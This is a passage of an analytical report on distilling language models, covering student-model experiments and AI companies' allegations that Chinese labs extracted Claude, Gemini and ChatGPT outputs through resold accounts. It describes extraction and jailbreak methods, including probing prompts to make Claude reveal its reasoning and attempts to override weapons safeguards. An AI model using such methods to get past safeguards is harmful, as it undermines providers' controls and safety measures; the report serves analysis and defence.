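| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student came within ten points of R1 on all four tests. It has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, but almost as many active ones.

The transfer can be uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests but scored about half as much on science questions and less than half as much on programming. A method for solving competition problems apparently fits into a very small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge does, which agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found about facts.

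DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. After more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the same base model after distillation. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score to 60.0%, still below the distilled model's single-attempt score.

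Reinforcement learning probably also took more compute. The model had to write more than 5 million attempts and learn from them, whereas the distilled model trained two or three times on 800,000 finished examples. If the texts had the same average length, reinforcement learning used roughly three to four times as much compute.

The comparison leaves out the cost of building R1, the teacher model. A developer that had to build R1 just to train one 32-billion-parameter student would probably be better off training the student directly, but a company that uses a rival's model pays only for the answers.

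DeepSeek's result also doesn't give the compute multiple m from the previous section, because a single reinforcement learning run doesn't show how much longer the model would have needed to reach 72.6%, or whether it ever would have. The distilled students could also have scored higher with more training, since DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve them substantially.

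The model trained without a teacher may still have had outside help. Its 32-billion-parameter base model is newer than OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and its pre-training data may have included text from other companies' models. If so, both models in the main comparison benefited from some distillation. In another experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024. DeepSeek chose this older model because it predates o1, so its training data could not have included reasoning traces from such models. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

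### Why 1,000 examples can be enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After removing faulty records, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces.

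Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini, the teacher model, scored 60.0% on AIME, so fine-tuning closed about 70% of the initial gap between the two models on that test.

Careful selection explains a lot of this efficiency. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the cleaned pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is just one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000, and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. But the researchers had to send all 59,000 questions to Gemini first, because they chose examples partly by trace length. A provider counting exchanges would have seen 59 times as many as ended up in the training set.

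Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples can be enough because they "activate" an ability the student largely acquired in pre-training, which covered trillions of tokens and included a great deal of reasoning. A model may have learned all the algebra a competition problem requires but still stick with the first approach it tries. The traces give it examples of working through the steps, checking a result and starting again after a mistake.

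The errors in the training answers support this explanation. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the student can't have improved mainly by memorizing right answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found something similar with a smaller student, whose math and coding scores hardly changed when up to 30% of its training answers were deliberately wrong.

Still, nobody has established that the original Qwen model already had the ability in a usable form. Muennighoff and colleagues had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, and it still fell short of the fine-tuned model. The doubt about Qwen's pre-training data also applies here. If Qwen had already learned from other models' reasoning, the 1,000 examples were only the last part of a much larger transfer, and a base model without that history might need many more.

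The student may also have copied the appearance of long reasoning better than its benefits. Muennighoff and colleagues raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30, by controlling how long the model reasoned. They either cut its reasoning off at a limit or prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) finds that the apparent link between longer reasoning and higher scores comes largely from the cut-offs, which lower the model's performance. By contrast, models such as R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, can exceed their earlier best when they reason for longer.

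### Teachers, student size and data

Muennighoff and colleagues list AIME 2024 scores for several students with 32 billion parameters, so their teachers can be compared. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are open models from other groups, and QwQ-32B-Preview is an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The s1 score was measured without controlling reasoning length.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Teacher's score | Student's score |
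|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 79.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 32B student from DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 79.8 | 72.6 |

Each student reached between 79% and 91% of its teacher's score. Sky-T1 had seventeen times as much data as s1 but a weaker teacher, and scored lower. With R1 as the teacher, increasing the number of examples from 17,000 to 800,000 added about nine points. The teacher seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples, but these comparisons are rough because the groups chose their questions differently and the test is small.

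The returns from extra data also diminish in theory. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound on the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Under common assumptions, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. A developer would need four times as many examples to halve the bound, and duplicates would not count. Diao and colleagues add that copying one skill takes far less data than copying a model's general behavior, because the questions need to cover fewer subjects.

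A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* describes how the student's error first falls and then rises as the teacher gets larger. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A likely reason is that a small network can't represent the distinctions a very large one makes, so it learns more from a teacher closer to it in capability.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) examined whether a developer could predict the best teacher size from the student's size alone. Its pilot experiments used teachers of different sizes, with each student made by removing parts of its teacher and then trained on that teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* cites earlier work in which the best teacher's size grows roughly in proportion to the student's. Its own formula gives the same relationship in the special case where each teacher has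 had the most efficient amount of training for its size.

If this pattern holds for the largest models, a company training a student with hundreds of billions of parameters has less reason to worry that its teacher is too strong. The numbers may not carry over to a rival's model, though, because a developer with only API access cannot cut Claude down to make a student and may not even know how large Claude is.

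None of the four students in the table beat its teacher, and Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit on the student's. But a distiller can assemble training data better than the teacher's usual output. R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in a typical attempt, but given 64 attempts at each problem, it solves 90.0% of them at least once. Someone who can check the answers could ask repeatedly and keep only the correct ones.

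### Answers without the reasoning

Since providers now hide or summarize their models' reasoning, it matters how much a student model can learn from the rest of the response. Jiang partly answered this question using Qwen3-14B, an open model, as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Jiang collected the teacher's responses to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests, then trained one student on the full responses and another on the same responses with the reasoning removed.

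The student that saw full responses solved 67.8% of the problems in MATH-500, while the student that saw only final answers solved 31.4%. On a set of short Python tasks, the student with full responses scored 91.5%, and the student without the reasoning did slightly better. Jiang's explanation is that code already contains the reasoning behind it. A working function shows every step the program takes, whereas an answer of "42" doesn't show how to solve the equation.

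Part of the drop in mathematics may occur because a model trained on thousands of bare answers stops writing out steps it could work through before. Jiang compares students with different training data, so we can't tell from the 31.4% how much is knowledge the student failed to gain and how much is ability it lost.

The experiment also removed more than commercial providers usually do. Jiang ran the teacher with its long private reasoning switched off, so the deleted text was the ordinary explanation in the answer, which commercial models still give their customers. A model trained on those explanations is closer to the student that scored 67.8% than to the one that scored 31.4%.

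The result suggests that hiding a model's reasoning offers little protection on short coding tasks. In long programming jobs, a model also has to decide which files to read, what to test and when to give up on an approach. Many of these decisions are visible in the commands it issues, even when its reasoning is hidden, so a student model might still learn from them. Jiang's tasks each asked for a single function, so they don't show whether it would.

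### What transfers badly

A student model's low single-attempt score can partly reflect unreliability. DeepSeek tested its students on AIME 2024 both with one attempt and by taking the most common of 64 answers. The second method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, matching the 32-billion-parameter student, although the smaller student was much less likely to answer correctly on any one try. The same method raised R1's own score by only about seven points.

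Unreliability is especially harmful in long tasks. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A student that looks close to its teacher on short questions could therefore perform much worse than its teacher when it has to work alone for hours.

Distillation has struggled to transfer broad capability since the first experiments. In 2023, training LLaMA on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations made it worse at factual questions, and Gudibande and colleagues estimated that matching ChatGPT in general would take a dataset much closer in size to those used for pre-training. The student models of 2025 improved at the kinds of problems their teachers had demonstrated, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. The model in *s1* beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics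 test, by 56.7% to 44.6%, but trailed it on GPQA Diamond, a science test, by 59.6% to 73.3%. The mathematics score alone would therefore badly overstate how much the student had caught up.

The experimental evidence on whether safeguards transfer is thin and partly reassuring. Gudibande and colleagues tested their student models on prompts that tend to produce offensive text. The models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because they had learned to decline such requests the way ChatGPT does. That data came from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT and included its refusals. A developer interested only in coding would have little reason to ask questions the teacher refuses and would probably discard any refusals it received, so its student would see few examples of this behavior.

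In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that useful abilities generally transfer more easily than the controls around them. They formally define the concern as a student model that is close to its teacher in capability but far from it in properties such as consistent refusals and stability under altered prompts. The paper is purely theoretical. It proposes experiments that would measure both differences in matched students, but they have not been run.

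Some safeguards cannot transfer because they are not part of the model. DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get around its safety training. R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of them on its own, and to 4.3% with DeepSeek's separate risk control system, which checks requests and responses. A student trained on a model's answers doesn't get a copy of such a system, and neither does someone who downloads R1. These figures don't show whether distillation weakened R1's own safety training, since the companies dispute whether R1 had an outside teacher.

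### From small students to frontier models

All the students described here are small by the standards of the companies accused of unauthorized distillation. The largest has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3. The two experiments from 2026 used students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, although Diao and colleagues used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion.

A larger student could gain more or less than a small one. Gudibande and colleagues found that stronger base models produced better results, and in DeepSeek's experiment the larger Qwen students came closer to R1. These results suggest that a frontier developer could make very good use of a rival's answers. But that developer's own model may already be near the teacher's level. The model in *s1* started 33 points below Gemini on AIME, whereas a model that starts five points behind can gain very little by copying the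 teacher on the same kind of problem.

The benchmarks are also a poor match for what distillers reportedly want. Diao and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that the campaigns it detected concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding. The experiments cover reasoning well but test coding only through short exercises. None of the tests described above requires a model to use tools over a long session or to change a large codebase.

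In most of the experiments, researchers had easier access to the teacher model than they would in a covert campaign. DeepSeek owned R1 and could generate as many complete reasoning traces as it wanted, and Jiang ran an open model. Muennighoff and colleagues used a commercial API, but Google's service returned Gemini's reasoning trace along with the answer. A company that buys Claude's answers through resellers gets less of the reasoning and may not be sure which model produced the text.

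The missing experiment would give two copies of a frontier-scale base model the same reinforcement learning, but train only one of them on a rival's answers. The difference between them would show what the answers added to everything else the developer does. DeepSeek's comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model comes closest, but it tested distillation and reinforcement learning as alternatives, while real developers use both. A large developer could afford to run the full experiment, but one that had broken a rival's terms to do so would have strong reason to keep the result secret.

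## What AI companies report from their own usage records

The company that runs a teacher model can record the requests it receives and the accounts, payments and network addresses linked to them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used such records to report unauthorized distillation. The records can be good evidence that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, and sometimes of who did it. They are much weaker evidence of what the collector did with the answers, and the companies have published almost none of the underlying data.

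### OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports the claim that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's data to train a rival model without permission. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports a firmer version, in which OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

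OpenAI made a fuller case in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed that DeepSeek was using those labs' model outputs to train R1's successor.

OpenAI wrote that it had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who were developing ways around its access restrictions. The employees sent requests through third-party routers that disguised their origin, and had written code to collect outputs automatically. FDD adds that, according to the memo, DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers and may have tried to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons.

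OpenAI did not release the records behind these statements or say how many accounts or exchanges were involved, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek collected a few thousand answers or many millions. An employee who disguises a request has probably broken OpenAI's access rules, but may only want help with ordinary programming. Code that collects answers automatically is better evidence of distillation, but OpenAI has not published that code.

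In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) also points to a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve R1. That is compatible with OpenAI's claim but doesn't establish it, since external data can come from many places.

### Google's campaign of 100,000 prompts

Google published its own findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarizes. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks. Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

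Google says that its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it claims only to have "lowered the risk" of the attack, so some traces may have got out. The campaign's volume would have been enough for a serious experiment. For comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini 59,029 questions to build s1 and kept 1,000 of the answers.

The tracker does not name a company or a country for this campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, and says it saw no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it follows. Mahmood cites the tracker when listing Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, but the February edition doesn't support that claim.

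### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published far more numbers than OpenAI or Google. They come from its February post, a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, and its September threat report. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld (2026) reported its main figures on 24 June in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

In the table, agentic skills are those a model needs to carry out long, multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Kernels are small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip.

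| Disclosure | Firm | Dates of traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills or material targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Agentic coding, tool use |
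| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering, kernels, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network | Reasoning traces, answers to customers' requests |
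| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces, answers to customers' requests |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading |

All the dates are in 2026. The three firms in the February post together used about 24,000 accounts. The September rows add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. In September Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, but gave no count for either.

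The June and September figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The campaign described in the letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. If the traffic was steady, about 23 million of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges took place after 1 May and may also be included in the September figure of 151 million. The total since 22 April would then be about 157 million, not the 180 million that simple addition gives.

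The two disclosures also imply a steep rise in traffic. Subtracting 23 million from the September figure leaves 128 million exchanges for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day, about three and a half times the earlier average. Alibaba may have sent far more traffic after Anthropic wrote to the Senate, or Anthropic may have later linked more accounts to Alibaba, including some that were active in May, but Anthropic has not said which.

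The account numbers are just as hard to reconcile. The letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size. The figures could be consistent if the second pool was large or if most accounts lasted only a few days.

Totals are also a poor way to compare firms, because Anthropic measured them over different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day (12.1 million in 14 days), more than three times Moonshot's rate, although Moonshot has the larger total. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February count in a little over four hours. Anthropic has not said whether DeepSeek's traffic started before those 14 days or continued after them.

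### Customers' requests and bought transcripts

In February, Anthropic described labs that sent large numbers of prompts they had written for distillation. In some of the September cases, the prompts came from the labs' own customers instead.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude through a network of resold accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It says Moonshot presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with a narrower group. Its software recognized customers who reached DeepSeek's models through outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of them.

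Xiaomi's MiMo models answered customers as usual, but Xiaomi allegedly saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Xiaomi had offered MiMo-V2-Pro in a free trial, which it then extended, and most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect material, but free trials are also an ordinary way to launch a product, so the timing is only suggestive.

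Real customers' requests are valuable because good prompts are scarce. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that getting the prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset. Customers supply varied, realistic prompts, and long coding sessions contain the kind of work developers want their models to learn.

The same variety makes such traffic harder to recognize. Anthropic's February post lists the signs of distillation as a huge volume of requests in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that matches what a developer would want for training. Thousands of customers asking about their own work would look much more like normal use. To detect it, a provider would have to rely on the accounts and the route the requests took.

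Anthropic supports its claim about customers with examples of their requests. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests sent through DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A lab is very unlikely to invent such material to train a model, so if Anthropic has described it accurately, real users wrote at least some of the requests.

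Labs can also buy conversations with a rival's model without sending it any requests themselves. Some resellers save their users' conversations, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime's training material included transcripts bought this way. Anthropic cannot count these exchanges for SenseTime as it does for Alibaba, because the accounts belonged to someone else. A reseller can also sell the same transcript to several labs.

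The case against MiniMax is less direct. Anthropic says MiniMax owns a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. But a reseller of American models in China could be a profitable business, because customers there can't buy access to Claude directly. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but it does not show what MiniMax did with the exchanges.

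### How Anthropic attributes traffic to a lab

A provider has to show that many accounts work together, that they are collecting training material, and that they belong to a particular lab, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

Anthropic connected the accounts by looking for coordination. In the February case against DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at synchronized times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its requests over many accounts to get answers faster and avoid detection.

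Repeated prompts are the main evidence that requests are meant for distillation. Anthropic describes variations of a prompt for careful data analysis arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, though a single such request would be unremarkable. In the Alibaba case, the software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests to find wording that would make Claude reveal its reasoning, a test an ordinary customer would have little reason to run. Most of the requests failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

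Anthropic identifies the lab behind the requests mainly from network addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This could be very strong evidence, but Anthropic has not said what the metadata contained. A match with a staff member also doesn't show that the company's leaders approved the work.

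Anthropic also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This switch is weaker evidence than the comparison with product plans, because any heavy user of Claude might try a better version on the day it comes out.

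Resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. In September it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore cannot safely assign all of an account's requests to one lab and has to sort them individually. It has not explained how it sorted them or how many it could not assign. Mistakes could attribute one lab's exchanges to another, or count an ordinary customer's requests as distillation.

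In some cases Anthropic may have had much better evidence, because the labs' staff used Claude as a programming assistant. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to build the systems it uses to develop models. Someone who asks Claude to debug a training program may reveal the training data and the model being trained. Such records could link the collected answers to a specific model trained on them.

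Anthropic says that Alibaba turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data and used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic has not published its basis for this claim, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes from Alibaba's own code, public information about Qwen or an inference.

Anthropic also says that in some of the February cases, other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. This is useful support if those companies reached their conclusions separately, but they may not have. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. If one company tells another which network addresses belong to DeepSeek, the second company's finding partly repeats the first.

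Anthropic's account is also hard to reconcile with US agencies' claim, in their September joint advisory, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases it reports involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempts to distill Fable that it describes were by Zhipu.

### From exchanges to training data

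Many of the exchanges in Anthropic's counts did not produce a new training example. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges from one ten-day period, and says that most of them served to clean up reasoning traces Zhipu had already collected. However, it counted only 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning software. Zhipu may have used several requests to clean each trace, which would explain the gap, but Anthropic does not say so.

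In another project, Zhipu used Claude as a secondary teacher. It wrote cybersecurity exercises, had another American company's model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the solutions. Anthropic's records would show the grades, while the solutions would be in the other company's records.

Some of DeepSeek's February requests had little to do with capability. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

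The counts can also be too low, because Anthropic can count only what it detects, and bought transcripts may not appear under the buyer's name. In one of the biology cases in its September report, a platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations, which hid what the platform's users were asking. A lab may also collect answers from several American companies. So although Anthropic's figures overstate how much training material came from the exchanges it detected, they may understate how much a lab got in total.

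Still, the largest campaigns could easily have produced enough data for serious training. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert puts typical fine-tuning datasets for reasoning at about a million prompts. Alibaba could have discarded 99% of its 151 million exchanges and still had a dataset of that size. The volume alone doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the data, or that the training worked.

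In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert examined the February figures and reached different conclusions about the three firms. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were barely enough for a substantial experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next main model. He thought a small team had probably run them without most of the company knowing. He also doubted that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader during a live reinforcement learning run, because it had spread its access over so many accounts.

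Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax's exchanges, and thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he called quantity a crude measure. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a lab has to experiment before the data is useful. He concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training.

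Lambert's judgment of DeepSeek may have been too dismissive even for February. In the experiments on small student models, 1,000 well-chosen examples greatly improved a model's mathematics, and about 800,000 were enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model close to R1. Lambert himself writes that a lab can gain a great deal from a little data in an area where it has little of its own. His estimate also doesn't cover the traffic of July 2026, when DeepSeek allegedly made about eighty times as many exchanges in two weeks.

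In his later article, published before the September report, Lambert argued that distillation was losing importance because labs now get more of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning. He expected distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field, and gave the example of a physics benchmark on which American models were far ahead. He also noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two leading open projects struggled to improve their datasets by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked better.

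Anthropic disagrees about the size of the benefit. It says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. It also says that student models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards did not transfer. These results would be important, partly because published experiments have hardly tested them. But the report does not name the student model or give the amount of data or the scores. The gains might be much smaller for a student already close to Claude than for a weak one.

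### Private evidence from a competitor

To check Anthropic's figures, an outsider would need the logs, the list of accounts and the rules for assigning requests to labs. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and government authorities, but not with the public. Other parts of its September report disclose more. For example, Anthropic published the domain names and network addresses for a network of deceptive dating apps so that others could look for the same operators, but it published no such list for the distillation campaigns.

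The companies have reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Customers' messages contain personal information, and a lab that learned how Anthropic had identified it could avoid the same mistake next time. An independent reviewer could examine the logs without publishing them, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released such a review. Readers therefore can't inspect the standard behind the "high confidence" Anthropic expresses in its attributions.

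The companies also compete with the firms they accuse, and they want help from the government. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic asked Congress in its June letter to penalize labs responsible for distillation, close loopholes in the chip controls and make it easier for American labs to share information. Anthropic told the senators that distillation turns American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". Anthropic would benefit from all three measures.

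Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its technical lead as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore has some commercial reason to stay quiet about rivals copying its product. But it can also use the accusations to argue that Chinese models are good only because they copied Claude, which would reassure investors.

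Some press reports have made the accusations sound more legally settled than they are. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three labs in February of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post cites the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. The reported use of stolen credit cards and passwords would be more serious, but Anthropic attributes it mostly to the resellers and has not shown that the labs knew about it.

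Music publishers have sued Anthropic itself for training Claude on song lyrics without a license. In one claim, they seek over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic says the training was fair use. The lawsuits affect how much sympathy the company gets, but not whether the counts from its usage records are right.

### Replies from the accused companies

The accused companies have said little in public. On 24 February, a day after Anthropic's first post, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no official statement disputing the claims. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Freifeld asked about the June letter for Reuters, or in September, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI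 labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). This silence is not an admission, since a company may decline to comment for legal or political reasons.

The most detailed rejections have come from others in China. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told the state newspaper Global Times that Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He said that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors and that the whole industry uses distillation. About eleven weeks after the article appeared, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well. In the summer, China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar American claims about Kimi K3, in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated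 (CSET, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

Distillation is common practice, but that does not address the allegations about false accounts and secretly forwarded requests. A lab could respond to these allegations by showing where its training data came from, or by letting an outsider compare its records with Anthropic's.

Some independent writers accept that the February campaigns took place but disagree about the reason. Interconnected, a technology blog unconnected with Lambert's Interconnects, argues that the labs were short of good data. On this view, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax because all three were independent companies that struggled to obtain such data, while other Chinese labs had less need to distill. This explanation fits the February list well but the later accusations less well, because Alibaba and Xiaomi are large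 companies with huge numbers of users. Still, a company can have plenty of user data and lack good examples of a model completing a long programming task.

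## What government findings and Chinese documents show

Since April 2026 the US government has repeated many of the companies' accusations and added some of its own. Its agencies may have intelligence that no AI company has, but they have published their conclusions with little of the evidence. Some Chinese papers and patents openly describe training on American models' outputs. These documents are easier to check than the government's claims, but they mostly concern small models.

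### The White House memo

In a memo to federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that foreign entities, most of them in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. They avoided detection with tens of thousands of proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Defense One (2026) points out that Kratsios named no companies, so outsiders had no particular model to examine.

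Kratsios also conceded that models developed this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times. According to ASIS International, he warned instead of products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks and cost a fraction as much. His concession is consistent with the experiments on small student models, which came close to their teachers in competition mathematics but fell further behind in science and programming. Kratsios did not estimate the shortfall, so his description could fit a model with 95% of the original's performance or one with 60%.

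He expected the shortfall to grow. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes his argument that, as defenses improve, companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. Better defenses would mainly threaten a company's next model, because a model already trained on a rival's answers keeps what it learned after the rival closes the account. They could affect a current model only if its developer had trained it on answers the provider had deliberately made worse.

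In the memo, the government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares these steps to earlier American measures that failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property. He also criticizes the memo for leaving out chip export controls, and suggests that the White House may have avoided the subject because President Trump was about to meet President Xi. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as part of an effort to unite Congress and the executive branch behind one agenda.

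In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* criticizes him for offering no evidence. Moonshot denied the claim and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the White House, saying that month that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

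### Six companies and their alleged teachers

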